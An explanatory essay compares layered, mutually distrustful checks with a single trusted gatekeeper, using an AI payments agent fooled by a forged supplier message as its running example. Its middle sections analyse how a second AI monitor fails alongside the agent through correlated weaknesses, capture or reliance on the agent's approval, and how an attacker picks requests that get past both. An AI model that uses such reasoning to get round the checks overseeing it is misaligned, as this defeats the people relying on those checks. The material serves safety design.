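# Defence in depth versus a single trusted gatekeeper: how checks that do not trust one another resist bad actors

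## What are layered checks, and what is a single trusted gatekeeper?

Defence in depth means guarding against a harm with several checks, so that if one fails, the others can still stop it. A check, or layer, is any person, rule, program or AI model that can stop or flag an action. A single trusted gatekeeper is one person, model or organisation whose approval is enough by itself. Nuclear engineers, missile crews and banks have worked with both designs for decades, and companies that let AI systems act on their behalf now have to choose between them.

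A company might use an AI agent, a language model connected to software tools, to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent can read the accounts mailbox, edit supplier records and send bank transfers. A message arrives under the name of a regular supplier, with new bank details and a request to pay the 200,000 pounds now due into the new account. The message may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, or it may come from a thief.

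Four checks could stop the message from leading to a payment. The agent may refuse. A second model may read the request and the agent's proposed action, and flag them. A fixed rule in the payment software may hold any transfer above 50,000 pounds to an account the company has never paid. And a human approver in another department may have to confirm the change, say by ringing the supplier on the number in the company's records. If the company relies only on the agent's judgement, the agent is a single trusted gatekeeper. So is a finance director who signs off every payment alone. A company that requires all four checks has, at least nominally, defence in depth.

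Any of these checks can err in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. A rule that blocked every transfer would have a miss rate of zero, but it would also block every legitimate payment the company tried to make.

### Barriers against accidents

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the military. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Defense in Depth*, NRC historian Thomas Wellock traces it to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line would meet another behind it. The people responsible for the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, borrowed the image. Their "lines of defense" included sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, trained operators, and backup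 power and cooling. If both the main shutdown system and its backup failed, a third would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied the newer term to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the mature version of defence in depth. In a water-cooled reactor, four physical barriers usually contain the radioactive material: the fuel itself, its cladding, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment system. Five levels of equipment and procedures, ranging from careful design to off-site emergency plans, protect those barriers and the public. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails. The advisers call independence between the levels "a key element" because a fire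 or an earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it. They also warn operators that having spare layers does not justify running the plant with one missing.

Having two checks does not make them independent. Mary Drouin, a programme manager at the NRC, uses pumps to explain the difference between redundancy, independence and diversity in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (2016). Redundancy means having several pumps where one would do. Independence means giving each pump its own piping and compartment. Diversity means using pumps that work differently, such as one driven by a motor and another by steam. In the payment example, two copies of the same reviewing model are redundant, while a model and a telephone call are diverse. But if the approver takes the supplier's telephone number from a record that the agent can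 edit, the two checks are not independent, because whoever controls the agent can also decide who answers the phone. The supplier record is then a common dependency, which is something that several checks rely on and whose failure disables them together.

People use "defence in depth" more loosely than these definitions suggest. The term "has not always been used or defined consistently", according to *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), and early reactor experts disagreed about whether physical barriers mattered more than active shutdown systems or operators' conduct.

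Outside nuclear engineering, most people know the idea from the psychologist James Reason's comparison of a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and in a working system the holes open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system, such as the operators at Chernobyl who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers built in, perhaps years earlier, and that have no effect until something triggers them. An approver who clicks "confirm" without ringing anybody commits an active failure.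 The editable telephone number is a latent condition, which somebody could find and fix before any thief wrote in.

According to Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, the Swiss cheese model took about ten years to reach its familiar form, and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall directly influenced it. The model is well known, but people interpret it differently. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 health-care quality and safety professionals who said they knew the model well. On average, they agreed with Perneger's interpretation on about two thirds of the points, where guessing would have produced half. Asked how to make a system safer in the model's terms, 76 chose plugging a hole and only 27 chose adding a slice, which is odd given that the model depicts layers of defence. These figures are rough because the respondents were volunteers and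 Perneger wrote the answer key.

A more important limit for the payment example is that Reason drew the model for accidents. Nothing in it represents a person who inspects the slices, finds the holes and waits until they line up. Perneger describes the model as directing attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". That slightly overstates the randomness, since Reason wrote that mishaps tend to fall into recurrent patterns.

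### Adversaries, and the checks people built against them

Unlike an accident, an adversary can study the checks and try again with a better attempt after failing. If the company's rule holds new transfers above 50,000 pounds, a thief who knows the limit can ask for five payments of 40,000, a pattern that chance would very rarely produce. A check's miss rate on ordinary errors may therefore be a poor guide to how well it performs against someone who is trying to get past it.

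In *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, Gregoire writes that defence in depth is well defined for nuclear safety, but that no comparable guidance exists on independent levels of security against intruders. Gregoire does not count a site's physical barriers as independent, even though they look like layers, because they all serve to detect or delay intruders, which achieves something only if a response follows.

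It helps to say which adversary a design is meant to stop, because the same four checks perform differently against each.

An outsider has no authority in the company and can act only through what the company receives, in this case a forged message. All four checks still work as designed, and the outsider must get the request past every one of them.

An insider has legitimate access and misuses it. A clerk in the accounts department might change the supplier's record by hand and let the agent pay a real invoice into the wrong account. The agent and the second model would detect nothing unusual in the message, because it is genuine. The clerk may also know the rule's limit and which approver is in a hurry on Fridays.

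The third adversary has taken over one of the checks, for instance by stealing the approver's password, bribing the approver or rewriting the second model's instructions. The captured check has a miss rate of 100 per cent for this attacker's requests, however well it did in testing. If it was the only gatekeeper, the attacker gets the money. If other checks remain, the outcome depends on whether they verify requests themselves or defer to the captured one. Mutual distrust means that each check verifies for itself and gives no weight to another check's approval. Capture can also spread through collusion, in which checkers cooperate with one another, or with the party they check, to let a forbidden action through.

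Institutions that handle weapons and money have long planned for disloyal insiders. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how the two officers in a Minuteman missile control centre each had a launch key and had to turn the keys in unison, with the switches 12 feet apart so that nobody could turn both alone. It adds that a launch also needed a second "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post. Two officers who conspired in one bunker could not have launched by themselves. The decision to launch, however, had a single trusted gatekeeper. Only the President could authorise it, and the crew's task was to verify that the message was authentic. Many real systems layer their checks on some questions but not others.

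Banks use separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one can complete it alone. The Basel Committee (2024), which sets international standards for bank supervision, expects banks to separate the functions of committing the bank, paying away its funds, and accounting for its assets and liabilities. An employee who could do all three could invent a debt, pay it and hide it in the books. The two-person rule, which bankers call the four-eyes principle, is narrower and requires two authorised people to approve an action. Its everyday form is "maker and checker", in which one employee enters a transaction and another confirms it. Regulators sometimes use "four-eyes" more broadly. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* uses it to cover segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. Experiments can test whether a second approver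 makes bribery harder in practice.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information in computers. They called one of them "separation of privilege". They argued that a lock that needs two keys is sturdier than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations, so no one accident, trick or betrayal is enough to open it. They credited the observation to Roger Needham, and gave bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as existing examples. Their wording covers both accidents and adversaries, which the Swiss cheese model does not. But another principle on their list, to keep the protection mechanism as small and simple as possible, favours a single gatekeeper that somebody can inspect line by line. A further principle, to minimise any mechanism that many users share,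 is an early warning about common dependencies.

Business computing followed in 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had concentrated on keeping military secrets and neglected the accuracy of commercial records. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, their remedy rested on separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", which let users change data only through approved procedures. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* points out that commercial records have the advantage of describing physical things. Somebody can count the stock in the warehouse and compare the total with the ledger. The approver's telephone call is a similar check, provided the approver calls the right number.

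### Three ways to combine checks

Having several checks settles little until the company decides how their answers combine. It can require all of them to agree. It can accept approval from any one. Or it can use k-of-n approval, under which any k of the n approvers must agree before the action goes ahead. The other two rules are its extremes, with k equal to n and k equal to 1. For three approvers the choices look like this:

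| Rule | Approvers a thief must win over | Refusals that block an honest payment |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 3 | 1 |
| Any two of three must agree | 2 | 2 |
| Any one suffices | 1 | 3 |

In general, if a payment needs the consent of k of n approvers, a thief must win over k of them, and n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop the payment. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of approvers, making theft harder means it takes fewer absent or overcautious approvers to hold up honest business. The only way to improve protection against both problems is to add approvers.

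The reactor barriers and the cheese slices follow the first rule, since a hazard has to get past every layer. The missile procedure combined two rules, since both officers had to agree but either of two outside sources could supply the remaining vote. People often adopt the "any one suffices" rule without meaning to. A company that appoints a deputy to approve payments while the usual approver is away lets a thief try whichever approver is more careless, though the company may see the deputy as an added safeguard.

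The table counts approvers as if a thief had to win over each one separately. Two approvers who share a password count as one. An extra check also lowers the probability of a miss by less if it tends to fail on the same cases as the other checks.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, a part is trusted if the system fails when that part fails, so whether a part is trusted depends on the system's design. A part is trustworthy if evidence about it gives good reason to think it will not fail. If the AI agent alone decides on payments, it is trusted even if nobody at the company has confidence in it. A scrupulous auditor whose objections have no effect on payments is trustworthy but not trusted.

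Layers reduce how much the company has to trust any one part, but they do not remove the need for trust. When all four checks must agree, the company does not trust any single one to prevent theft, but it still trusts each to respond, because an approver who never answers leaves the supplier unpaid. The company must also trust the software that counts the approvals and releases the money, because a thief who can alter that software can bypass all four checks.

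Nuclear engineers face the same problem with the reactor pressure vessel, the steel vessel around the core. The IAEA advisers accept that independent levels of defence against its sudden failure may not be feasible. In such cases, they recommend careful choice of materials, periodic inspection and extra safety margins to make the part itself trustworthy.

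## How much protection does a second check add?

The protection a second check adds is the share of the first check's misses that it catches. Its miss rate on harmful requests in general can be a poor guide to that share.

Suppose the company in the payment example sends a large set of harmful requests to its AI agent and, separately, to the second model that reviews the agent's actions, and each lets 5 per cent through. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculation leaves out the fixed rule and the human approver for now, so a theft succeeds only if the agent and the second model both miss it.

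### Multiplying the miss rates

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the agent misses 500. If the second model also misses 5 per cent of those 500, then 25 get past both, which is 0.25 per cent of the total. The general rule behind this is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

For any two checks, the chance that both miss is the first check's miss rate times the second's miss rate on the cases the first missed. Two checks are independent if a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other will miss. The chance that both miss is then the product of their ordinary miss rates. With n independent checks that each have miss rate p, the chance that all of them miss is p to the power n.

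The product shrinks very fast as checks are added, which is much of the appeal of defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques for AI systems that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that the techniques always fail together, they still all fail 10 per cent of the time, and nine of them add nothing. The company's two checks would both miss a request 0.25 per cent of the time if their failures were independent, and 5 per cent of the time if they were perfectly correlated. If the two never missed the same request, the figure would be zero.

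### Why separately built checks still miss the same requests

Some harmful requests are harder to spot than others. Suppose 90 per cent of them are crude, and each check misses only 1 per cent of those. The other 10 per cent are well-made forgeries, and each check misses 41 per cent of those. The average miss rate is still 5 per cent, since 0.9 × 1 plus 0.1 × 41 is 5. Suppose also that whether one check misses a particular request does not affect whether the other misses it.

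Of 10,000 harmful requests, 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are hard. The agent misses 90 of the easy ones, and the second model misses about one of those 90. The agent misses 410 of the hard ones, and the second model misses 168 of those 410. In total, 169 requests get past both checks, or 1.69 per cent, nearly seven times the rate given by the product rule.

The second model misses about 34 per cent of the requests that the agent misses. The model has not become any worse, but these requests are harder than the ones the company tested on because 82 per cent of them are forgeries.

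The general result comes from software engineering. Engineers who wanted very reliable programs, for aircraft controls for example, proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what this could achieve. Their central quantity, written θ(x), is the proportion of all the versions that programmers might write which would fail on input x. It measures how difficult that input is. Two versions picked separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that might arrive gives:

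P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product rule. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative. In the payment example, the first term is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.0144, for a total of 0.0169, so most of the joint misses come from the spread in difficulty.

Eckhardt and Lee proved that the versions fail independently only if every input that can arise is equally difficult. Keeping the teams apart prevents copying and shared misunderstandings, but it leaves the hard inputs as hard as they were. Even versions that rarely fail may not fail independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, single versions fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, and the designer wants a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but the designer needs seventeen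 with a spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable to expect.

They had no data on real difficulty, so they had to assume its spread. But later experiments with human programmers found more joint failures than independence predicts, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports the same result with AI. The size of the effect in the payment example is also plausible. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews a 1985 experiment with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70 per cent of the first version's failures. In the payment example, the second model catches 66 per cent of the agent's misses, compared with the 95 per cent it would catch under independence. The 1985 experiment concerned bugs, though, and nobody was looking for inputs that would defeat both versions.

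The formula describes an average over all pairs of checks that someone might build. A particular pair can do much better or much worse, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the company has to measure the pair it has.

### A second check with different weaknesses

The variance appears in Eckhardt and Lee's formula because both versions come from the same pool, so whatever is difficult for one is difficult for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If designers build the two versions by deliberately different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes:

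P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, zero if there is no such tendency, and negative if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the pair does better than independent checks would.

The table pairs the same agent, which misses 1 per cent of easy requests and 41 per cent of hard ones, with four different second checks. "Easy" and "hard" mean easy and hard for the agent.

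| Second check | Misses of easy requests | Misses of hard requests | Its average miss rate | Both miss, usual mix | Both miss, hard requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weaknesses as the agent | 1% | 41% | 5% | 1.69% | 16.8% |
| Equally good on everything | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 2.05% |
| Strong where the agent is weak | 5.4% | 1% | 5% | 0.09% | 0.41% |
| Strong where the agent is weak, but worse overall | 11% | 1% | 10% | 0.14% | 0.41% |

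In the second row, one check fails equally often whether the forgery is good or bad, and that is enough to restore the product rule. The telephone call to the supplier may be close to such a check. It fails when the approver is in a hurry or rings the wrong number, and neither depends much on how well the thief writes.

Some purchasing departments might get the last row wrong, though the arithmetic is clear.

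The check in the last row misses twice as many requests as the one in the first row, but when each is paired with the agent, the last row's pair lets through only a twelfth as many. A company that bought the two checks with the best separate test scores would choose the wrong pair.

Using different methods does not guarantee a negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could justify assuming one in a real application, and the only negative figure they report comes from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. They claim only that some difference between the two methods is better than none, as long as the methods are equally good on average. If the second method is bad enough, it will miss many of the agent's hard requests too, and the company would have been better off with two checks of the better kind.

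*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to one AI model that writes software and another that checks it for flaws. Ghanem argues that if both models learned from the same data, the first tends to write flaws that the second tends to classify as normal, which raises the covariance. The same reviewing model may therefore be independent of one writing model and closely correlated with another. Ghanem proposes a ratio for measuring the independence of a given pair.

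### An attacker chooses the request

The averages so far assume that harmful requests arrive in a fixed mix of nine easy ones to each hard one. That assumption is reasonable for faults in a pump, but a thief who knows that crude messages fail will send only forgeries, and 16.8 per cent of those get past the original pair (0.41 × 0.41). The company's test results, though accurate for the mix it tested, understate this thief's chance of success.

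A thief can also try again. If each attempt has a 0.25 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or 22 per cent. If the chance per attempt is 1.69 per cent, that figure rises to 82 per cent. A thief who sends only hard requests has an 84 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

Applying the product rule to the test scores suggests that the second check raises the average number of attempts a thief needs from 20 to 400, a factor of 20. Against a thief who sends only hard requests, the second check still helps, but it raises the number only from about 2.5 to 6, a factor of 2.4.

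Real attempts are rarely independent. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so resending a rejected request achieves nothing. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a program that fails on some input will fail on it again whenever the same conditions recur, until somebody fixes the fault. A thief who finds one message that works can therefore reuse it. The company can also learn from failed attempts. If it freezes an account after three flagged requests, a thief with only hard requests to send has a 42 per cent chance of success before the freeze.

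Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the covariance formula to computer security, using two programs that watch a network for intruders. Some security specialists object that attacks are deliberate, so probability does not apply to them. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the probabilities describe the uncertainty of the defender, who does not know what is coming even if the attacker does. I find no fault in this reply, but the defender still needs a probability for each kind of attack, and the attacker controls how common each kind is.

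They advise measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, because a single average hides the type an attacker would pick.

Measuring misses by type of request also gives the company a guarantee that holds even if the checks are not independent. On any one type of request, a pair of checks cannot miss more than the better of the two misses alone. If the second check is strong where the agent is weak, that limit is 1 per cent on both easy and hard requests. If the two checks have the same weaknesses, the limit on hard requests is 41 per cent. These limits may not hold if the types are too broad, because a thief may find a kind of forgery within the "hard" group that both checks nearly always miss.

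More testing provides only limited assurance. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester must see about 4,600 cases in a row without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 times. By the same arithmetic, the company would need to test about 1,840 harmful requests without a joint miss to be equally confident that the joint miss rate is 0.25 per cent or less. The result would apply only to requests drawn from the same mix as the test. If half of the real requests were forgeries instead of a tenth, the original pair would let through 8.4 per cent.

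### Shared causes set a floor

Differences in difficulty are one reason why checks fail together. Another is a common dependency, such as a shared power supply or administrator's password. Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model, which the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) sets out for nuclear plants. It splits a component's total failure probability, Q, into two parts:

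Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures that affect one component alone. The second covers failures from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause takes out every component in the group. For n checks, the chance that all of them miss is then roughly:

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

Adding more checks of the same kind shrinks only the second term, so the total cannot fall below the first term, βQ.

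*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites earlier work on hardware in which beta ranged from 0.07 to 0.4, though the data were scanty. With a 5 per cent miss rate, those values give a floor between 0.35 and 2 per cent. So even at the lowest value, a hundred checks would miss more than the 0.25 per cent that the product rule gives for two.

A beta of 0.315 gives the same 1.69 per cent for two checks as the example with easy and hard requests. The two models then part ways:

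| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, easy and hard requests | All miss, beta of 0.315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.69% | 1.69% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.69% | 1.58% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.12% | 1.58% |

A company that has measured only how often its two checks fail together cannot tell whether a third would more than halve the miss rate or barely change it. It has to find out why the two fail together. Another check may help if the cause is forgeries that are hard to detect, but if the cause is a password that opens every check, the company should deal with the password instead.

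Improving the checks individually may not lower the floor either. Littlewood warns that beta may not stay constant as components get better, because engineers may remove mostly unshared faults. If the company halved each check's miss rate to 2.5 per cent without changing the shared cause, the floor would stay at 1.58 per cent and beta would double to 0.63.

The beta-factor model is crude because it allows only for one failure or total failure. According to the NRC, plant operators in the United States have mostly replaced it with models that give separate probabilities to two components failing together, three failing together, and so on. The simple version remains useful where data are scarce, as they usually are, even for nuclear plants. Pumps of different types can still share a weakness. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and steam-driven pumps. In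 its handbook, the NRC advises analysts not to model such shared parts explicitly, because the few recorded cases would make the estimates too uncertain, but it acknowledges that this may understate the risk.

Beta also depends on the threat. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses and were designed so that any one could keep the service going. A flood at one site has almost no effect on the others. An attacker who must guess a different password for each server has about 13 times the work. But if all 13 run software with the same hidden flaw, an attacker who has broken into one can break into the rest with very little extra work.

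### The price in blocked payments

When every check must approve a payment, each added check can also block an honest one. If three checks each independently block 2 per cent of honest payments, then 0.98³, or 94.1 per cent, get past all three, and 5.9 per cent are blocked. Ten such checks would block 18 per cent.

Independence matters much less for false alarms than for misses. If the three checks never blocked the same good payment, the total would be 6 per cent, close to the 5.9 per cent for independent checks. If they always blocked the same ones, it would be 2 per cent. Checks that resemble one another therefore cause fewer false alarms in total, but they also catch fewer thefts.

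Whether another check is worth adding depends on how common theft is. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 payment requests are harmful, with the usual mix of easy and hard cases, and that every check has the same weaknesses as the agent. On average, the first check stops 9.5 thefts and holds up about 200 honest payments. A second stops another 0.33 thefts and holds up 196 more payments, and a third stops another 0.10 and holds up 192 more. For each theft it stops, the first check holds up about 21 honest payments, the second about 590, and the third about 1,900.

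The third check may still be worth its cost. If each theft would cost 200,000 pounds, the check saves about 20,000 pounds for its 192 held payments, or about 104 pounds per payment. Clearing a held payment by telephone should cost less than that. If the typical theft were 5,000 pounds, the check would save about 2.60 pounds per held payment, and the company would do better without it.

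## Why should the checks not trust one another?

A company needs its second check most when the first has failed. If the second model approves whatever the agent has approved, it fails whenever the agent does, so a thief who subverts the agent can ignore the second model.

### The same payment with and without a link

Suppose the forged message fools the agent. The agent enters the new bank details, marks the supplier as verified and proposes to pay the 200,000 pounds. Whether the other three checks catch the fraud depends on where they get their information.

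In one version of the company, the later checks rely on the earlier ones. The second model sees only the agent's summary, which describes a routine change of details that the supplier has confirmed, so it does not flag the change. The payment software holds large transfers only if the supplier lacks a "verified" mark, so it lets this one through. The approver sees three green ticks and clicks "confirm", which gives the thief four approvals for fooling one check.

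In the other version, each check verifies for itself. The second model reads the original message alongside the supplier's old invoices. The payment software compares the account number with the bank's record of past payments, which the agent cannot edit, and holds the transfer. The approver rings the number in the signed contract and reaches somebody at the supplier who knows nothing about a new account. The thief would have to defeat each check separately.

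An auditor with a list of the company's controls would find the same four in both versions. The auditor would have to ask what each check reads and who can change it to see the difference.

Even a partial link between the checks lets through many more harmful requests. If the second model accepts one in ten of the agent's approvals without looking, the share of harmful requests that both miss rises from 0.25 per cent, the figure for two independent checks, to 0.725 per cent, nearly three times as much. Once a thief has captured the agent, the same link raises the chance that a harmful request gets past the second model from 5 to 14.5 per cent.

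No check should rely on another's approval, but the checks can still share warnings, because when all of them must agree, heeding a warning can only stop a payment. They can also share evidence that the recipient can verify. The agent may forward the supplier's message to the approver, but the approver should give no weight to the agent's opinion of it. The drawback is that several checks do some of the same work.

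### What an attack costs

One way to compare designs is by the cost of the cheapest successful attack on each. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and breaks it down into smaller goals. The attack costs the sum of the smaller goals if the attacker must achieve all of them, but only as much as the cheapest one if any of them is enough.

Suppose it costs a thief 10,000 pounds to subvert the agent, 20,000 to subvert the second model and 30,000 to subvert the approver. This example omits the fixed rule to keep the sums short.

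| Design | What the thief must subvert | Price (thousand pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | All three | 60 |
| Any two must approve | Agent and second model | 30 |
| Any one can approve | Agent | 10 |
| All three must approve, but the second model accepts the agent's approvals | Agent and approver | 40 |
| All three must approve, but the other two accept the agent's approvals | Agent | 10 |
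| All three must approve, but one administrator account, which costs 8 to break into, controls them all | The account | 8 |

If every check must approve, and a common dependency that costs d to subvert controls all of them, the price of an attack is:

price = the smaller of (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) and d

where c₁ to cₙ are the prices of the separate checks. The dependency caps the total. In the last row the company has three checks, yet it is cheaper to rob than a company that relies on the agent alone and has no such account.

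The formula also shows where to spend money. Making the approver ten times harder to bribe would leave the price at 8, because the thief would still pay for the account instead. Moving one check out of the account's reach would raise the price, because the thief would then have to pay for both the account and that check. The price would be 18 if the company moved the agent, 28 if it moved the second model and 38 if it moved the approver, so it should move the approver, the strongest check, first.

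In an example from Schneier, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for 20,000 dollars. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to 80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to 60,000, because the thief switches to threats.

In practice these prices are guesses, and adding them up assumes that beating one check doesn't make a similar one cheaper to beat. Even a total of 60,000 pounds would not deter a thief who was confident of collecting 200,000, so the company may need to limit how much one set of approvals can release. Attackers also differ in what they will do. Schneier remarks that organised criminals may accept the risk of jail, whereas bored graduate students studying a system seldom resort to bribery or blackmail.

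### How many approvers should have to agree?

Under k-of-n approval, a wrongful payment needs k corrupt approvers. If each of the n approvers is corrupt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least k corrupt ones is:

P(wrongful approval) = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. If three of five approvers must approve, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113 per cent. Adding the chances of four and five gives 0.116 per cent.

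The opposite risk is deadlock, in which too few approvers are available to approve a legitimate payment. The table also assumes that each approver has a 5 per cent chance of being absent, again independently.

| Approvals needed | Chance of wrongful approval | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.26% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.26% |
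| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The columns mirror each other because theft takes k corrupt approvers and deadlock takes 6 − k absent ones. A single approver would carry a 5 per cent risk of each. Requiring three of five approvals cuts both risks by a factor of about 43. Requiring only one of five makes theft more likely than with a single approver, and requiring all five makes deadlock more likely.

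A company can use different rules for different actions. It might require three of five approvers to pay a new account but let any one of them freeze a payment, because it can send a wrongly frozen payment the next day but may never recover a stolen one.

These figures depend heavily on the approvers being independent. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody takes over the login system all five approvers use. The risk of wrongful approval under three-of-five then rises from 0.12 to about 1.1 per cent. Under five-of-five it rises from almost nothing to 1 per cent, so the stricter rule hardly helps. Approvers who recruit one another are not independent either.

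### Splitting a key

All the approvals still depend on the software that counts them, though cryptography can reduce the company's reliance on it. Suppose the bank releases money only on instructions signed with the company's secret key, a long number. If the key is split among the five approvers so that any three can rebuild it but fewer cannot, two approvers can't sign a payment on their own, even if the software miscounts.

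*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Say the secret is 7. The company draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each approver one point on it. The first three approvers get the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two approvers can draw the line and read off the 7. One approver has only one point, and lines through that point cross the axis at every height, so that approver can't work out the secret alone.

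To require three approvers, the company uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general it picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1:

q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

The secret D is the value of q at x = 0, and approver number i receives q(i). Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainders after division by that prime. To anyone with only k − 1 pieces, every possible secret is then equally likely, so no amount of computing power helps them find the real one.

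Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one piece of the key. The signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. A dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a signature. Shamir recommends the scheme for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate. With five pieces and a threshold of three, the company can lose any two pieces and still sign, and a thief who steals any two learns nothing about the key.

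The company can also replace all the pieces without changing the key, by choosing a new polynomial with the same D. Old pieces don't work with new ones, so if the company replaces them every six months, a thief who steals one a year never gets three that work together. Senior people can also hold more pieces than others. In one of Shamir's arrangements, the president has three and can sign alone, which is convenient but makes the president a single trusted gatekeeper.

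The scheme still requires some trust in the signing device. Shamir points out that the device stores no secret, so it doesn't need to be protected against inspection. But the whole key exists inside it for a moment, and a thief who had altered the device could keep a copy and sign without the executives from then on. The scheme also proves only that three people used their cards, not that they looked at the invoice.

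### When one party tells the others different things

Checks that verify for themselves may still receive different data. Suppose a thief has taken control of the server that holds the supplier records. The server sends the second model the supplier's original account number but sends the payment software the thief's. The second model approves a payment to the supplier and the software pays the thief, though each acts correctly on the data it received. To detect this, the two would have to compare their data, and in a larger group some checks might misreport what they received.

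*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem about an army. A commanding general sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat. Some of them, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. The generals can talk to one another, but nobody can prove what anybody else said.

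If even one of three generals is a traitor, the loyal ones cannot be sure of acting together. Suppose a commander gives orders to two lieutenants, Anna and Ben. The commander tells Anna to attack, but Ben tells her that the commander ordered him to retreat. Either Ben is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Anna cannot tell which. If Ben is the traitor, she must attack, because the loyal commander ordered it. Since the other case looks identical to her, she must attack in that case too. By the same reasoning, Ben must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. So a treacherous commander can make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

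The result extends to larger groups. If nine generals could cope with three traitors, then three generals could each play the parts of three of the nine, and those three could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. In general, tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 parties.

Four generals can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard, one directly and two second-hand. If a lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones each have two true reports and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. With more traitors, the lieutenants need further rounds of messages to report what they heard from one another. Before *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*,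 by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, engineers had generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate a fault in one of them.

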